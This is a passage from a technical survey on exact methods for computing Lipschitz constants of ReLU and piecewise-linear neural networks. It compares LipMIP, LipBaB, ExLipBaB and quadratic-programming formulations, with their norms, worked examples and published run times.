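Jordan and Dimakis tried several stopping points on random networks with 16 inputs and two hidden layers of 16 units each, where the exact constant averaged 1.009. Stopping at a gap of 100 per cent gave an average upper bound of 1.937 and took 133 seconds, compared with 363 for the exact constant. If the gap is measured relative to the best solution, as above, the best gradients found averaged at least half of 1.937, or 96 per cent of the exact value. Most of the remaining time went into proving that no larger gradient existed. Stopping at a gap of 10 per cent saved only 7 seconds.

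### Several outputs

When the output is a vector, the Jacobian $J$ is a matrix, and the program must maximize its operator norm. Jordan and Dimakis reduce this to the single-output case by giving the outputs weights. For any vector $v$ of weights, $v^\top f(x)$ is a single number with gradient $J^\top v$, and

$$L^{(\alpha,\beta)}(f,\mathcal X)=\max_{x\in\mathcal X}\ \max_{\|v\|_{\beta^*}\le1}\ \|J(x)^\top v\|_{\alpha^*},$$

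where the stars denote dual norms. The solver chooses $v$ together with $x$. Only the start of the backward pass changes. In place of the constant vector $c$, it begins with $Y_{h+1}=C^\top v$, where $C$ is the output weight matrix. The last hidden layer then multiplies a variable by an on/off variable, so it needs switch constraints and bounds like the other layers.

This works if the set of allowed vectors $v$ can be described by linear constraints, possibly with binary variables. Jordan and Dimakis call such an output norm linear. For the 1-norm, each entry of $v$ ranges from −1 to 1. For the infinity-norm, the absolute values of the entries sum to at most 1. Some optimal $v$ then has a single nonzero entry, so the network's Lipschitz constant is the largest Lipschitz constant of any single output.

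They also design a linear norm for classifiers, the cross-norm. A classifier chooses the class with the highest score, so its answer depends on differences between scores. The cross-norm of a change in the scores is the largest absolute change in any score or in any difference between two scores. For the change (3, −2, 1) it is 5, which is the change in the difference between the first and second scores. The definition includes single scores because differences alone do not give a norm, since raising every score by the same amount leaves every difference unchanged.

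Let $L$ be the Lipschitz constant for the cross-norm, and suppose the winning class's score exceeds every other class's score by at least $\mu$. The difference between any two scores can change by at most $L$ times the distance the input moves, so the label stays the same for every input change smaller than $\mu/L$ that remains in the region. Computing $L$ takes one program instead of a separate program for each rival class.

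On networks with 100 classes, computing a version of the cross-norm restricted to the winning class was about 15 times faster than solving the separate programs, and Jordan and Dimakis report that the resulting bound was 4.5 times as loose. This factor does not measure how much the safe distance shrinks, because their formula for the separate programs uses the smallest pairwise constant, while the cross-norm constant is at least as large as the largest one. Measuring the shrinkage would require dividing each rival class's margin by its own pairwise constant and comparing the smallest result with $\mu/L$.

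### Why the Euclidean norm does not fit

The published version of LipMIP supports the 1-norm or the infinity-norm for inputs and any linear norm for outputs, so it does not support the 2-norm for either. A mixed-integer program with finitely many binary variables describes a finite union of polytopes, one for each setting of those variables. The points whose 2-norm is at most 1 form a round ball, which is not a finite union of polytopes. One reviewer concluded that extending LipMIP to the 2-norm would require fundamentally new ideas.

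The infinity-norm constant roughly bounds the 2-norm constant. For $d$ inputs, the 2-norm constant is at most the infinity-norm constant and at least that constant divided by $\sqrt d$, so with 784 inputs the two bounds differ by a factor of 28. One could also replace the 2-norm ball with a polytope. With two inputs, a regular polygon with 16 corners determines the constant to within 2 per cent, but the number of corners needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

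For a single output, squaring the norm gets round the obstacle. The squared length of the gradient $g$ is $Jg$, where $J$ is the gradient written as a row. We can compute $Jg$ by sending the vector $g$ forward through the network, multiplying by each weight matrix without its bias and switching with the same on/off variables:

$$\|g\|_2^2=c^\top\mathrm{diag}(a_h)\,W_h\cdots\mathrm{diag}(a_1)\,W_1\,g .$$

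Every step is an affine map or a switch, so a third pass through the network makes the squared 2-norm a linear objective. It works because the gradient takes only finitely many values, so the program never has to describe the whole ball. In the running example on the box, the third pass yields

$$a_1(2a_1-1)+a_2(2a_2-1)-(a_1+a_2-1).$$

When $a$ is 0 or 1, $a(2a-1)$ equals $a$, so the expression is 1 for every pattern, and the 2-norm constant on the box is 1.

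The extra pass adds one switch for every undecided unit, and the intervals for its values widen from layer to layer, so its linear relaxation is likely to be weak. The pass also does not extend to several outputs measured in the 2-norm, because the weight vector $v$ can then be any point on a sphere. Sbihi and colleagues instead allow quadratic terms in the program, which covers that case but requires a different kind of solver.

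## What other exact methods exist, and how do they handle the Euclidean norm?

The Euclidean norm is difficult for LipMIP because one linear program has to both determine the activation pattern and compute the norm of the gradient. Once the pattern is known, the Euclidean norm is easy to compute. It is the length of a vector for a single output and the largest singular value of a matrix for several outputs. LipBaB therefore searches over regions of inputs and computes norms only of matrices whose entries it already has. Another approach keeps everything in one program but allows quadratic terms.

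In February 2026, Splittgerber knew of only two methods, LipMIP and LipBaB, that had computed exact constants for trained networks. The 2024 paper that introduced the quadratic programs contains no experiments.

### LipBaB

Bhowmick and colleagues start with a box of inputs and first find out which units can switch inside it. To avoid the looseness of plain intervals in later layers, LipBaB writes each unit's value as a linear expression in the network's inputs for as long as it can, which is called symbolic propagation. Suppose $x_1$ lies between 1 and 2, $x_2$ lies between −0.5 and 0.5, and a unit in the second hidden layer receives

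$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)-1.5 .$$

Both inner units are always on, with values between 0.5 and 2.5. Interval arithmetic alone bounds the expression between −0.5 and 3.5, which doesn't determine whether the outer unit is on. Simplifying the expression symbolically gives $2x_1-1.5$, which lies between 0.5 and 2.5, so the outer unit is always on.

An undecided unit's output is not linear in the inputs, so LipBaB represents it with a new variable that ranges from 0 to the unit's upper bound, and continues with expressions in the old and new variables. If the new variable enters two later units with the same weight, it can still cancel when a deeper layer subtracts one unit's output from the other's.

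LipBaB next computes an interval for every entry of the Jacobian, much as LipMIP does. It then replaces each interval with its largest absolute value to get a matrix $U$, whose norm is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant. This is because any Jacobian $A$ within the intervals satisfies $|A_{ij}|\le U_{ij}$ for all entries, which implies $\|A\|_p\le\|U\|_p$. If we replace the entries of the vector that $A$ stretches most with their absolute values, its length stays the same, and $U$ stretches the new vector at least as much. This argument holds for every $p$, so the algorithm works for every $p$-norm.

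LipBaB then splits the region by the sign of one undecided unit's input. It always picks a unit from the earliest layer with an undecided unit. All earlier layers are decided, so the unit's input is a known linear function on the region, and the split adds one linear inequality to each half. A unit from a deeper layer might switch along a bent surface, in which case the halves would not be polytopes.

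For each half, a linear program checks whether any input satisfies all the inequalities. A filter then goes through the remaining undecided units in order and tests both signs of each. If only one sign is possible, the filter fixes the unit to that sign. It stops at the first unit that can take either sign, and LipBaB uses that unit for the region's next split. Every split therefore produces two nonempty parts, so if the box contains $r$ activation regions, LipBaB creates at most $2r-1$ subproblems.

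The algorithm keeps the subproblems in a priority queue sorted by upper bound and always splits the one with the largest bound. If a subproblem has no undecided units, its bound is the exact norm of a Jacobian that occurs in the region. When such a subproblem reaches the top of the queue, the search ends, because no other region can have a larger norm.

For the running example on the box with $x_1$ in [0.1, 1] and $x_2$ in [−1, 1], the third unit is always on, and the search goes as follows.

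| Region | Undecided units | Gradient | Bound in the 2-norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| whole box | first and second | both entries in [−1, 1] | √2 |
| x₁ + x₂ < 0 | none | (0, −1) | 1 |
| x₁ + x₂ > 0 | second | both entries in [0, 1] | √2 |
| x₁ + x₂ > 0, x₁ − x₂ > 0 | none | (1, 0) | 1 |
| x₁ + x₂ > 0, x₁ − x₂ < 0 | none | (0, 1) | 1 |

In the second row, the filter shows that $x_1-x_2$ must be positive, so it fixes the second unit as on. The exact constant is 1, and with three regions the search needs all $2\cdot3-1=5$ subproblems. In the third row, the interval bound allows both entries of the gradient to be 1, which is impossible. LipMIP's linear relaxation would settle that half in the infinity-norm without another split. LipBaB uses more splits, but its bounds take only a few matrix multiplications.

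LipBaB also computes global Lipschitz constants by marking every unit as undecided at the start and omitting the inequalities that define the input box. Unlike LipMIP, it needs no finite bounds for the units, because its linear programs only test whether a region is empty.

If the user accepts an approximation factor $k$, LipBaB stops as soon as its upper bound is at most $k$ times its lower bound. The lower bound stays at zero until some subproblem has no undecided units left. In nine of the twelve network-norm combinations that Bhowmick and colleagues tested, LipBaB returned the same number for a factor of 2 as for a factor of 1.5, probably because the upper bound was already within a factor of 1.5 of the first nonzero lower bound when that bound appeared.

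### What "any p-norm" means

Bhowmick and colleagues present LipBaB as the first exact method for every $p$-norm. The claim holds for networks with a single output, because the dual norm of a gradient is easy to compute. With several outputs, the method must still compute an operator norm after the state of every ReLU in a region is fixed, and this is NP-hard for rational $p$ other than 1 and 2. The difficulty is mostly theoretical for networks like the ones they tested, which have three outputs, because the search for the best output weights has only three dimensions.

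The Euclidean norm has a different disadvantage when there are several outputs, because replacing a matrix's entries by their absolute values can increase its 2-norm. This does not happen with the 1-norm or the infinity-norm, whose operator norms depend only on the entries' absolute values. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) has 2-norm √2, but replacing the −1 by 1 raises it to 2. LipBaB's bound can therefore be too large even when the intervals have shrunk almost to points, and the excess disappears only when the last unit is decided. Ignoring the signs increases the bound by at most a factor of $\sqrt m$ for $m$ outputs, or about 1.73 for three.

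### Activation functions other than ReLU

ExLipBaB extends the algorithm to every network made of affine maps and continuous piecewise linear functions. Besides ReLU, this covers LeakyReLU (which has a small positive slope for negative inputs), learned piecewise linear functions, max-pooling and GroupSort. GroupSort divides a layer's units into groups and sorts the values within each group. With groups of two, it is called MaxMin.

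Sorting appeals to people who want to train a network with a guaranteed small Lipschitz constant. They usually limit the norm of each layer, which works badly with ReLU. For example, the function $|x|$ has slope 1 or −1, but writing it as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ takes two layers of norm √2, whose product is 2. Splittgerber cites a proof that no ReLU network with a smaller product of layer norms can represent $|x|$. A sorting network can represent it with two layers of norm 1. It maps $x$ to the pair $(x/\sqrt2,\,-x/\sqrt2)$, sorts the pair, and multiplies the difference between the larger and the smaller number by $1/\sqrt2$.

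One could rewrite sorting using ReLU, since $\max(a,b)=b+\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b)$, and then apply the older methods. Splittgerber objects that this makes the network much larger. The usual way of passing the signed number $b$ through a ReLU layer also violates general position, so LipMIP's guarantee would no longer hold.

In ExLipBaB, a split produces one subproblem for each linear piece of the activation function that the region can reach. A LeakyReLU unit has two pieces. A sorting group of size $g$ has one piece for each possible order, so a pair has 2 pieces and a group of four has 24. Fixing the order decides every unit in the group at once.

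The interval bound also needs a more general form. A ReLU layer multiplies each number by its own factor, so its matrix is diagonal, but sorting a pair either leaves the two numbers in place or swaps them. If the order is undecided, each of the four entries of the pair's matrix can be 0 or 1, so the interval matrix also contains the matrix of four ones. That matrix has a 2-norm of 2, although the two matrices that can actually occur have norm 1. Each layer of undecided pairs can therefore double the bound.

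This probably explains why some of ExLipBaB's first bounds are poor. For a MaxMin network trained to predict wine quality, the first bound was 11.09, while the product of the layer norms was 3.78 and the exact constant was 2.79. For the ReLU network of the same shape, the first bound of 4.78 was better than the product of 5.86. Starting from the smaller of the two bounds would take almost no extra computation.

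Splittgerber also replaces the initial lower bound of zero with the largest Jacobian norm at a set of sample points. On the ReLU wine network, 5 million grid points gave a lower bound of 1.677, close to the exact constant of 1.74. This made the queue much shorter but did not change the number of iterations. An exact search has to split every subproblem whose upper bound exceeds the true constant, and a better lower bound only removes subproblems that would have stayed in the queue until the end. It therefore saves memory but not time in an exact run. It should save time in runs that accept an approximation factor, since they can stop before the search reaches a fully decided region.

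ExLipBaB also allows different norms for inputs and outputs, by slightly extending LipBaB's argument about $U$. Some of these combinations again give operator norms that are hard to compute. For example, the 2-norm to 1-norm operator norm of a Jacobian $J$ with $m$ rows is the largest Euclidean length of $J^\top s$ over all $2^m$ sign vectors $s$. Trying every sign vector is easy for three outputs but infeasible for a hundred.

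The printed pseudocode has a mistake at the end of the search. It discards fully decided subproblems after recording their norms, then takes the overall upper bound from the remaining subproblems. In the running example none remain, and in other cases the remaining ones may all have bounds below the true constant. The overall upper bound should be the larger of the value from the remaining subproblems and the current lower bound. This mistake does not seem to have affected the published values, because ExLipBaB reproduced the constants of all four networks in the LipBaB paper to more than ten decimals in the 1-norm, 2-norm and infinity-norm.

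### Problems that ExLipBaB found in earlier work

Bhowmick and colleagues cite Jordan and Dimakis for the claim, used in LipBaB, that only differentiable points matter. Theorem 1 of Jordan and Dimakis covers every Lipschitz function, and the LipBaB paper contains the short step from that theorem to differentiable points. Splittgerber therefore overstates the gap in LipBaB's theory by writing that Jordan and Dimakis prove such a result only for ReLU networks in general position. Splittgerber's own proof uses the same argument as the LipBaB paper.

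LipSDP, a widely used semidefinite program for upper bounds on the global constant in the 2-norm, has a more serious problem. Its "network" variant, which should have been the most accurate, has returned values below the exact constant, which are therefore not valid upper bounds. It returned 1.30 for the ReLU wine network, whose exact constant is 1.74, and 5,895 for a network trained on bike-sharing data, whose exact constant is 10,802.

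The cause is the constraints that this variant adds for pairs of units. They imply that if the inputs to two units change by the same amount, their outputs do too, which is false whenever one unit is on and the other is off. The program therefore excludes some behavior of real networks, and its maximum can be too small. The "neuron" variant, which has no such constraints, gave a bound of 1.84 for the wine network. Without an exact value for comparison, 1.30 would have looked like the better result.

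### The Euclidean norm as a quadratic constraint

Sbihi and colleagues stay closer to LipMIP and write a single program for the whole problem. Instead of computing the gradient from the output backwards, they send a direction $y_0$ forward through the network and maximize the size of the resulting output change. For a network with affine maps $M_kx+b_k$ for $k=1,\dots,K$, the program in the 2-norm is

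$$\begin{aligned}\max\quad & \|y_K\|_2^2\\ \text{subject to}\quad & \|y_0\|_2^2\le 1,\quad y_1=M_1y_0,\quad y_k=M_k\,\mathrm{diag}(\sigma_{k-1})\,y_{k-1},\\ & x_k=\sigma_k\odot(M_kx_{k-1}+b_k),\\ & (\sigma_k-\tfrac12)\odot(M_kx_{k-1}+b_k)\ge\varepsilon,\end{aligned}$$

where $x_0$ is an input from the region, $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and each entry of $\sigma_k$ is 0 or 1. The last line ties the activation pattern to the input. A unit that is on must receive at least $2\varepsilon$, and one that is off must receive at most $-2\varepsilon$. The upper and lower bounds on each unit that LipMIP needs do not appear, so the program also makes sense when the region is the whole space. Solvers work much better with finite bounds, though, so in practice one would still want a box.

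For the running example, let $y_0=(p,q)$. The program maximizes the square of

$$\sigma_1(p+q)+\sigma_2(p-q)-\sigma_3\,p .$$

With any positive margin, one feasible choice is an input such as a large multiple of (−1, 2), where only the first unit is on, with the direction $(1,1)/\sqrt2$. The maximum is 2, which gives the correct constant, √2. With $\varepsilon=0$, the infeasible gradient (2, 0) at the origin gives a constant of 2 instead.

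The hard part of this program is the objective, because maximizing a sum of squares is not a convex problem. The other products are easier to handle. LipMIP's four switch inequalities exactly express the product of an on/off variable and a bounded number, and the constraint $\|y_0\|_2^2\le1$ is convex because it describes a ball.

Even this difficulty disappears when there is a single output. The output $y_K$ is then a number, and one can maximize it directly because replacing $y_0$ by $-y_0$ flips its sign. Rewriting the products with 0/1 variables leaves the ball constraint as the only nonlinear part. Relaxing those variables gives a convex problem called a second-order cone program, which commercial solvers can use inside branch and bound as they use linear programs.

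With several outputs, a solver has to bound the squares from above. On an interval from $l$ to $u$, it can replace $y^2$ by the straight line between the parabola's endpoints, which is too high by at most $(u-l)^2/4$. For $y$ between −4 and 4, the line is constant at 16, so the error at $y=0$ is 16. Splitting the interval at zero reduces the largest error to 4. The solver therefore has to split the ranges of continuous variables as well as the on/off variables, and it stops when the error is below a tolerance. Once every $\sigma_k$ is fixed, the answer is the largest singular value of a known matrix. LipBaB computes this value directly, but a general-purpose solver may waste time splitting more ranges to find it.

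Sending a direction forward also helps in the infinity-norm. The ball becomes a cube, so each entry of $y_0$ ranges from −1 to 1, and the program needs no binary variable for the sign of each gradient entry. For the digit classifier with 784 inputs and 60 hidden units, treated as a single-output network, this reduces the number of binary variables from 844 to 60. However, the derivatives need switch constraints in every layer. For the 1-norm, the program that Sbihi and colleagues give uses one binary variable per input to describe the absolute values of the entries of $y_0$. These variables are unnecessary, because the condition that the absolute values add up to at most 1 is convex and can be written with linear inequalities alone.

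It is unknown whether any of this is faster than LipMIP. Sbihi and colleagues leave the numerical study to later work. Sbihi, Couellan and Jan (2024) announce a comparison with other estimators in the abstract of their talk, *Mixed-integer quadratic programming formulations for computing the Lipschitz constant of ReLU networks*, but give no numbers.

### When the quadratic program is exact

With a positive margin $\varepsilon$, the program gives a lower bound. This bound can take only finitely many values, so it rises in steps as $\varepsilon$ shrinks and stops changing once $\varepsilon$ is small enough. Sbihi and colleagues prove that this final value is the exact constant if the set of inputs at which some unit receives exactly zero has measure zero.

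This condition is weaker than general position. With one hidden layer, it holds whenever every unit has a nonzero weight vector, because each unit then switches along a hyperplane. The running example is not in general position, but the program with a margin handles it correctly. If the network has no biases and the region is the whole space, the size of the margin does not matter, because scaling up an input moves it away from all the switching surfaces at once. In other cases, nobody knows in advance how small the margin $\varepsilon$ has to be, and $\varepsilon$ must stay well above the solver's tolerance to have any effect.

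The condition can fail with two hidden layers. Suppose the first layer computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, the second applies ReLU to each of them again, and the output is their sum. This network computes $|x|$, whose Lipschitz constant is 1. The second unit of the second layer receives exactly zero when $x$ is positive, and the first does when $x$ is negative. Every input therefore leaves at least one unit at zero, so the program has no solution for any positive margin. Networks with sparse weights and no biases are the most likely to have this problem, since the few units feeding into a given unit can easily all be off.

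The version without a margin, which gives an upper bound, does have a solution for this network, and its maximum is 1, the correct value.

### Upper bounds with a test for exactness

*Local Lipschitz Constant Computation of ReLU-FNNs* (Ebihara, Dai and colleagues, 2023) uses semidefinite programs to compute an upper bound on the local Lipschitz constant around a given input in polynomial time, then tries to show that the bound is exact. If this fails, the bound is still valid but may be too large.

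The semidefinite program for networks with positive output weights, which replaces signs with vectors, provides such a test. If the optimal vectors all lie on one line, they correspond to signs and the bound is exact. This happens for $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1)$, where the program returns the exact constant of 2 in the 2-norm. For the triangle network, the optimal vectors do not lie on one line, so the test fails. Since the problem is NP-hard, no polynomial-time method of this kind can succeed on every network unless P = NP.

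Other recent work does not add an exact method for the 2-norm. *HiQ-Lip* (He, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) estimates the global constant by dividing the work between a quantum and a classical computer. *Reliably-stabilizing piecewise-affine neural network controllers* (2021) computes exact constants for controllers that solve an optimization problem at every time step. It uses a mixed-integer linear program designed to be compatible with LipMIP and, like LipMIP, is restricted to the 1-norm and the infinity-norm.

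### The methods side by side

| Method | Norms | Activation functions | Region | Needed for an exact answer | If stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LipMIP | 1, infinity; other linear norms for outputs | ReLU | bounded polytope | general position | upper bound, and a lower bound in general position |
| LipBaB | any p, the same for inputs and outputs | ReLU | box or whole space | a reliable test for empty regions | upper bound; lower bound only after a region is fully decided |
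| ExLipBaB | any p for inputs, any q for outputs | any continuous piecewise linear function | polyhedron or whole space | a test that rejects regions without an interior | upper and lower bound from the start |
| Quadratic program with a margin | 1, 2, infinity | ReLU | any region with linear or quadratic constraints | a small enough margin, and units that receive exactly zero only on a set of measure zero | lower bound |
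| Quadratic program without a margin | 1, 2, infinity | ReLU | any region with linear or quadratic constraints | general position | upper bound |

For the Euclidean norm, LipBaB and ExLipBaB are the only methods in the table with published results on trained networks. Their weakness is the interval bound, which treats the entries of the Jacobian as independent and, in layers beyond the first undecided one, keeps using the unit states from the initial propagation. A mixed-integer solver accounts for these dependencies but has to handle the norm inside the program. The two approaches could be combined by having LipBaB's search call a linear or second-order cone program for the regions at the top of the queue. For a single output, this program would give a bound in the 2-norm that accounts for the dependencies between gradient entries, but it would require solving a convex problem for each region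 instead of multiplying a few matrices.

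## How large a network can exact solvers handle?

In the published experiments, the largest network that an exact method finished had 128 hidden units, with inputs restricted to within 0.05 of a given point in each coordinate. The largest ReLU network finished over the whole input space had 44 hidden units and took 11 hours. But size is a poor guide to difficulty. The computation took about a minute for a digit classifier with 16,520 weights on a small region, but was unfinished after 12 hours for a network with 864 weights over the whole input space.

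### Run times on record

Jordan and Dimakis timed LipMIP, Bhowmick and colleagues timed LipBaB, and Splittgerber timed ExLipBaB. The table's second column lists the number of inputs, the units in each hidden layer, and the number of outputs. MaxMin networks sort their units in pairs, and the others use ReLU. A number after ± is a standard deviation over networks or regions.

| Method, hardware and solver | Network | Region | Input norm | Time |
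|---|---|---|---|---|
| LipMIP (Intel i7-9700K, Gurobi, two threads) | digits 1 and 7, 784–20–20–20–2 | cube, radius 0.1 | infinity | 69 ± 70 s |
| | same | 1-norm ball, radius 0.1 | 1 | 4.6 ± 2.5 s |
| | same | 1-norm ball, radius 0.2 | 1 | 4.3 ± 1.2 s |
| | synthetic data, 10–20–30–20–2 | unit cube | infinity | 39 ± 35 s |
| | synthetic data, 10–20–30–2 | unit cube | 1 | 56 ± 79 s |
| | random weights, 16–16–16–2 | unit cube | infinity | 363 ± 305 s |
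| | same | unit cube | 1 | 19 ± 19 s |
| | 100 classes, 8–40–40–40–100 | cube, radius 0.1 | infinity | 98 ± 104 s for all rival classes |
| LipBaB (Google Colab, GLPK) | iris flowers, 4–5–5–3 | unit cube | 1, 2, infinity | 0.06 to 0.11 s |
| | synthetic data, 10–15–10–3 | cube, side 0.1 | 1, 2, infinity | 0.25 to 0.28 s |
| | synthetic data, 10–20–15–10–3 | cube, side 0.1 | 1, 2, infinity | 3.0 to 3.4 s |
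| | synthetic data, 10–30–30–30–3 | cube, side 0.1 | 1, 2, infinity | 56 to 79 s |
| ExLipBaB (AMD Ryzen 9 7900X3D) | abalone, 9–16–16–1 | whole space | 2 | 21 s |
| | same, MaxMin | whole space | 2 | 358 s |
| | wine, 11–12–12–1 | whole space | 2 | 37 s |
| | same, MaxMin | whole space | 2 | 2.4 s |
| | wine, 11–24–24–1 | whole space | 2 | unfinished after 12 hours |
| | same, MaxMin | whole space | 2 | 377 s |
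| | bike sharing, 13–20–16–8–3 | whole space | 2 | 10.9 hours |
| | same, MaxMin | whole space | 2 | unfinished after 24 hours |

The quadratic programs are missing because Sbihi and colleagues have published no run times for them.

Some of the LipMIP entries are uncertain. Jordan and Dimakis report the size of the synthetic-data networks inconsistently, as 50, 70 or 80 hidden units. Their 1-norm results for those networks list an error of 4 per cent for LipMIP and zero for the sampling method CLEVER. The two rows are almost certainly swapped, so the table above gives LipMIP the 56 seconds printed next to CLEVER. The 363 seconds for random networks come from their early-stopping experiment, which does not state its norm, though the size of the relaxation errors suggests the infinity-norm.

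Running times for different methods are hard to compare because both the computers and the input regions differ. LipBaB's networks with ten inputs look similar to LipMIP's, but a ten-dimensional cube of side 0.1 has one ten-billionth of the volume of the unit cube.

In 2022, Shi and colleagues ran LipMIP and LipBaB on the same networks, as baselines for their own upper bound. The networks had 16 inputs and ten classes. The two methods agreed wherever both finished. For a network with one hidden layer of 32 units, both returned 15.42, LipMIP in 7 seconds and LipBaB in 6. For one with two hidden layers of 64 units and a radius of 0.01, both returned 15.49, LipMIP in 8 seconds and LipBaB in 3. The results on harder instances don't show which method is faster, because the time limit was about 1,000 seconds for LipMIP and only about 60 for LipBaB.

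### Which units can switch

A unit that stays on or stays off throughout the region adds no cases to the search. Suppose a unit in the first hidden layer has weights $w$ and receives $z$ at the centre of a cube of radius $r$. Within the cube, its input ranges from $z-r\|w\|_1$ to $z+r\|w\|_1$, so it can switch only if

$$|z|<r\,\|w\|_1 .$$

This condition explains much of the table. The random networks have 32 hidden units but took LipMIP five times as long as the digit classifiers, which have 60. On the unit cube, a first-layer unit without a bias can switch whenever its weights include both signs, which is almost certain with 16 random weights. The digit classifiers' cubes had a radius of only 0.1, which leaves more units fixed.

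The 100-class networks had 120 hidden units, and LipMIP took about one second to compare the correct class with each of the other 99. These networks had only eight inputs, the radius was again 0.1, and Jordan and Dimakis had trained them with a penalty on the absolute values of the weights.

Such a penalty can help by shrinking towards zero the weights on pixels that are black in every training picture, as many at the edge of digit images are. Training without a penalty leaves these weights at their random initial values. They contribute nothing to $z$ on a real image, but they add to $\|w\|_1$, which makes it easier for the unit to switch somewhere in the cube. Nobody has isolated the effect on run time, since Jordan and Dimakis give no times for the same classifiers without the penalty.

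The results of Shi and colleagues suggest that such details of training matter. They trained five classifiers on all ten digits, with two hidden layers of 20 units, and LipMIP finished none of them within its 120-second limit. These networks had one hidden layer fewer than the classifiers that took 69 seconds on average, but they had more outputs and apparently no weight penalty. The regions may also have differed, so one cannot attribute the longer running time to a single cause.

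Solve times vary greatly even among networks with the same architecture and training recipe. Most of LipMIP's standard deviations are about as large as its average times. On the 100-class networks, LipMIP took 6 ± 14 seconds with the cross-norm restricted to the winning class, which suggests that a few hard instances took up most of the total time. A user therefore can't predict from the architecture alone whether a solve will take seconds or many minutes.

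### The radius of the region

As the cube grows, more units satisfy the switching condition, and the time rises steeply.

| Radius of the cube | LipMIP, two hidden layers of 64 ReLU units | ExLipBaB, wine network with 24 MaxMin pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8 s | – |
| 0.05 | 404 s | – |
| 0.1 | unfinished after 1,000 s | 5 s |
| 0.2 | unfinished after 1,000 s | 40 s |
| 0.4 | – | 136 s |
| 1 | – | 365 s |
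| whole space | – | 377 s |

The LipMIP times come from Shi and colleagues and the ExLipBaB times from Splittgerber. For ExLipBaB, doubling the radius from 0.1 to 0.2 multiplied the time by eight. The increase in time levels off near radius 1, probably because a cube of that radius already intersects almost all the regions that matter. The constant at radius 1 is 4.23, the same as over the whole space, compared with 3.32 at radius 0.1.

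The relevant radii for robustness are often small. A guarantee for input changes of up to 0.01 requires only the constant on a cube of that radius, which takes a few seconds to compute for the network with 128 hidden units.

### Depth, norm and activation function

Shi and colleagues also varied the depth, using layers of 32 units. LipMIP took 7 seconds with one hidden layer and 382 seconds with three, and it ran out of time with seven. The deeper networks also had more units, so these results don't isolate the effect of depth. But depth does make each unit harder to handle, because interval bounds widen from layer to layer and fix fewer units in advance.

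Depth can give a ReLU network a huge number of linear regions even when it has only one input. In the one-input networks from the hardness proof of Li and colleagues, 40 logical variables are enough that the steepest slope may lie in any of more than a trillion intervals. LipBaB's guarantee of at most two subproblems per linear region is therefore of little use for these networks.

The choice of norm has little effect on LipBaB's running time, because LipBaB uses the norm only to evaluate a matrix of bounds. Its largest network took 56 seconds in the 1-norm, 79 in the 2-norm and 60 in the infinity-norm. The norm can have a large effect on LipMIP, which took about 19 times as long in the infinity-norm as in the 1-norm on the random networks. The linear relaxation was also much looser in the infinity-norm, exceeding the exact constant by 462 per cent on average, compared with 168 per cent in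 the 1-norm, and branch and bound has to close that gap. The synthetic-data networks show no comparable difference in time. On the digit classifiers, the 1-norm was about 15 times as fast, but Jordan and Dimakis changed the shape of the region along with the norm, so the difference may not be due to the norm alone.

MaxMin activations sort units in pairs, which leaves fewer cases to check than ReLU does. Twenty-four ReLU units have about 17 million on/off patterns, whereas 12 MaxMin pairs have only 4,096 combinations of orders. ExLipBaB was accordingly 15 times as fast with MaxMin as with ReLU on the small wine networks, but it took 17 times as long with MaxMin on the abalone data, probably because its bounds were looser. Its first upper bound was 1.4 times the exact constant for the abalone ReLU network but twice the exact constant for the MaxMin one, and looser bounds leave more regions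 to split.

Splittgerber concludes that the complexity of the data matters even more than the size of the network, probably because more complex data leads to more linear pieces. The ReLU network for abalone has 32 hidden units and took 21 seconds, while the one for wine has 24 and took 37 seconds. The bounds may be part of the explanation here too, since the first bound for the wine network was 2.7 times its exact constant. There are too few networks to separate the effect of the data from that of the bounds.

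### What stopping early saves

Accepting an upper bound within a factor of 2 of the exact constant saves most of the solving time, at least on networks that the solver could have solved exactly. On the synthetic-data networks in the early-stopping experiment, LipMIP took 60 seconds to compute the exact constant, 51 seconds to reach a gap of 10 per cent, and 15 seconds to reach a gap of 100 per cent. Stopping at a gap of 1 per cent saved almost no time. The random networks followed the same pattern.

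LipBaB's times for its largest network are similar in this respect.

| Norm | First bound | Within a factor of 2 | Within a factor of 1.5 | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-norm | 0.2 s | 9 s | 22 s | 56 s |
| 2-norm | 0.2 s | 19 s | 26 s | 79 s |
| infinity-norm | 0.2 s | 19 s | 24 s | 60 s |

The first bound was about seven times too large in every norm. Bhowmick and colleagues observe that the method reaches a useful accuracy fairly quickly, then converges slowly as the number of subproblems grows.

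On networks far too large for LipMIP to solve exactly, stopping it early can give a very poor bound. For the network with 128 hidden units and a radius of 0.1, LipMIP's upper bound after 1,000 seconds was 102.6, while multiplying the layer norms gives 33.0 in a few milliseconds. For a network with seven hidden layers of 32 units, LipMIP's bound was 18,938 and the product was 181. It therefore makes sense to compute the product as well when stopping LipMIP early, and to keep the smaller number.

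### The worst case and the networks in use

On networks of this size, the exact methods run much faster than their worst-case running times. The digit classifiers with 60 hidden units have $2^{60}$ on/off patterns. Checking them all at a million per second would take more than 36,000 years, while LipMIP took about a minute. For LipBaB's largest network, the counting formula behind the region-listing algorithm gives a maximum of 53 million cells per hidden layer, or about $10^{23}$ regions after three layers. The small cube intersects only a fraction of these regions, and LipBaB uses the upper bounds to discard many of those.

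This advantage does not extend to networks of practical size. Even the small convolutional digit classifier that Shi and colleagues tested has about 9,000 hidden units, and they report no LipMIP or LipBaB result for it. ResNet-50, a standard image classifier from 2015, applies ReLU to about nine million numbers for each image, about 70,000 times as many as the largest network solved exactly. Large language models are bigger still, and most use smooth activation functions and attention, which are not piecewise linear, so the methods do not apply to them.

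Jordan and Dimakis did not expect LipMIP to scale to large image classifiers, and suggested using its exact values to judge faster estimators. Later code in the revbucket repository uses much of LipMIP's machinery to compute approximate bounds for networks with more outputs and other activation functions. Splittgerber expects branch and bound to handle only the smallest convolutional networks unless it exploits their structure and sparsity.

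### Newer solvers and hardware

Faster solvers and graphics processors do not seem to have raised the limit on network size. ExLipBaB, from February 2026, handles more kinds of network than its predecessors, but the largest network on which it finished has 48 hidden units. The review that Luo and colleagues published in July 2026 still presents LipMIP, from 2020, as the exact method for ReLU networks. Nobody appears to have published running times for LipMIP with a current version of Gurobi, or an exact Lipschitz solver that runs branch and bound on graphics processors.

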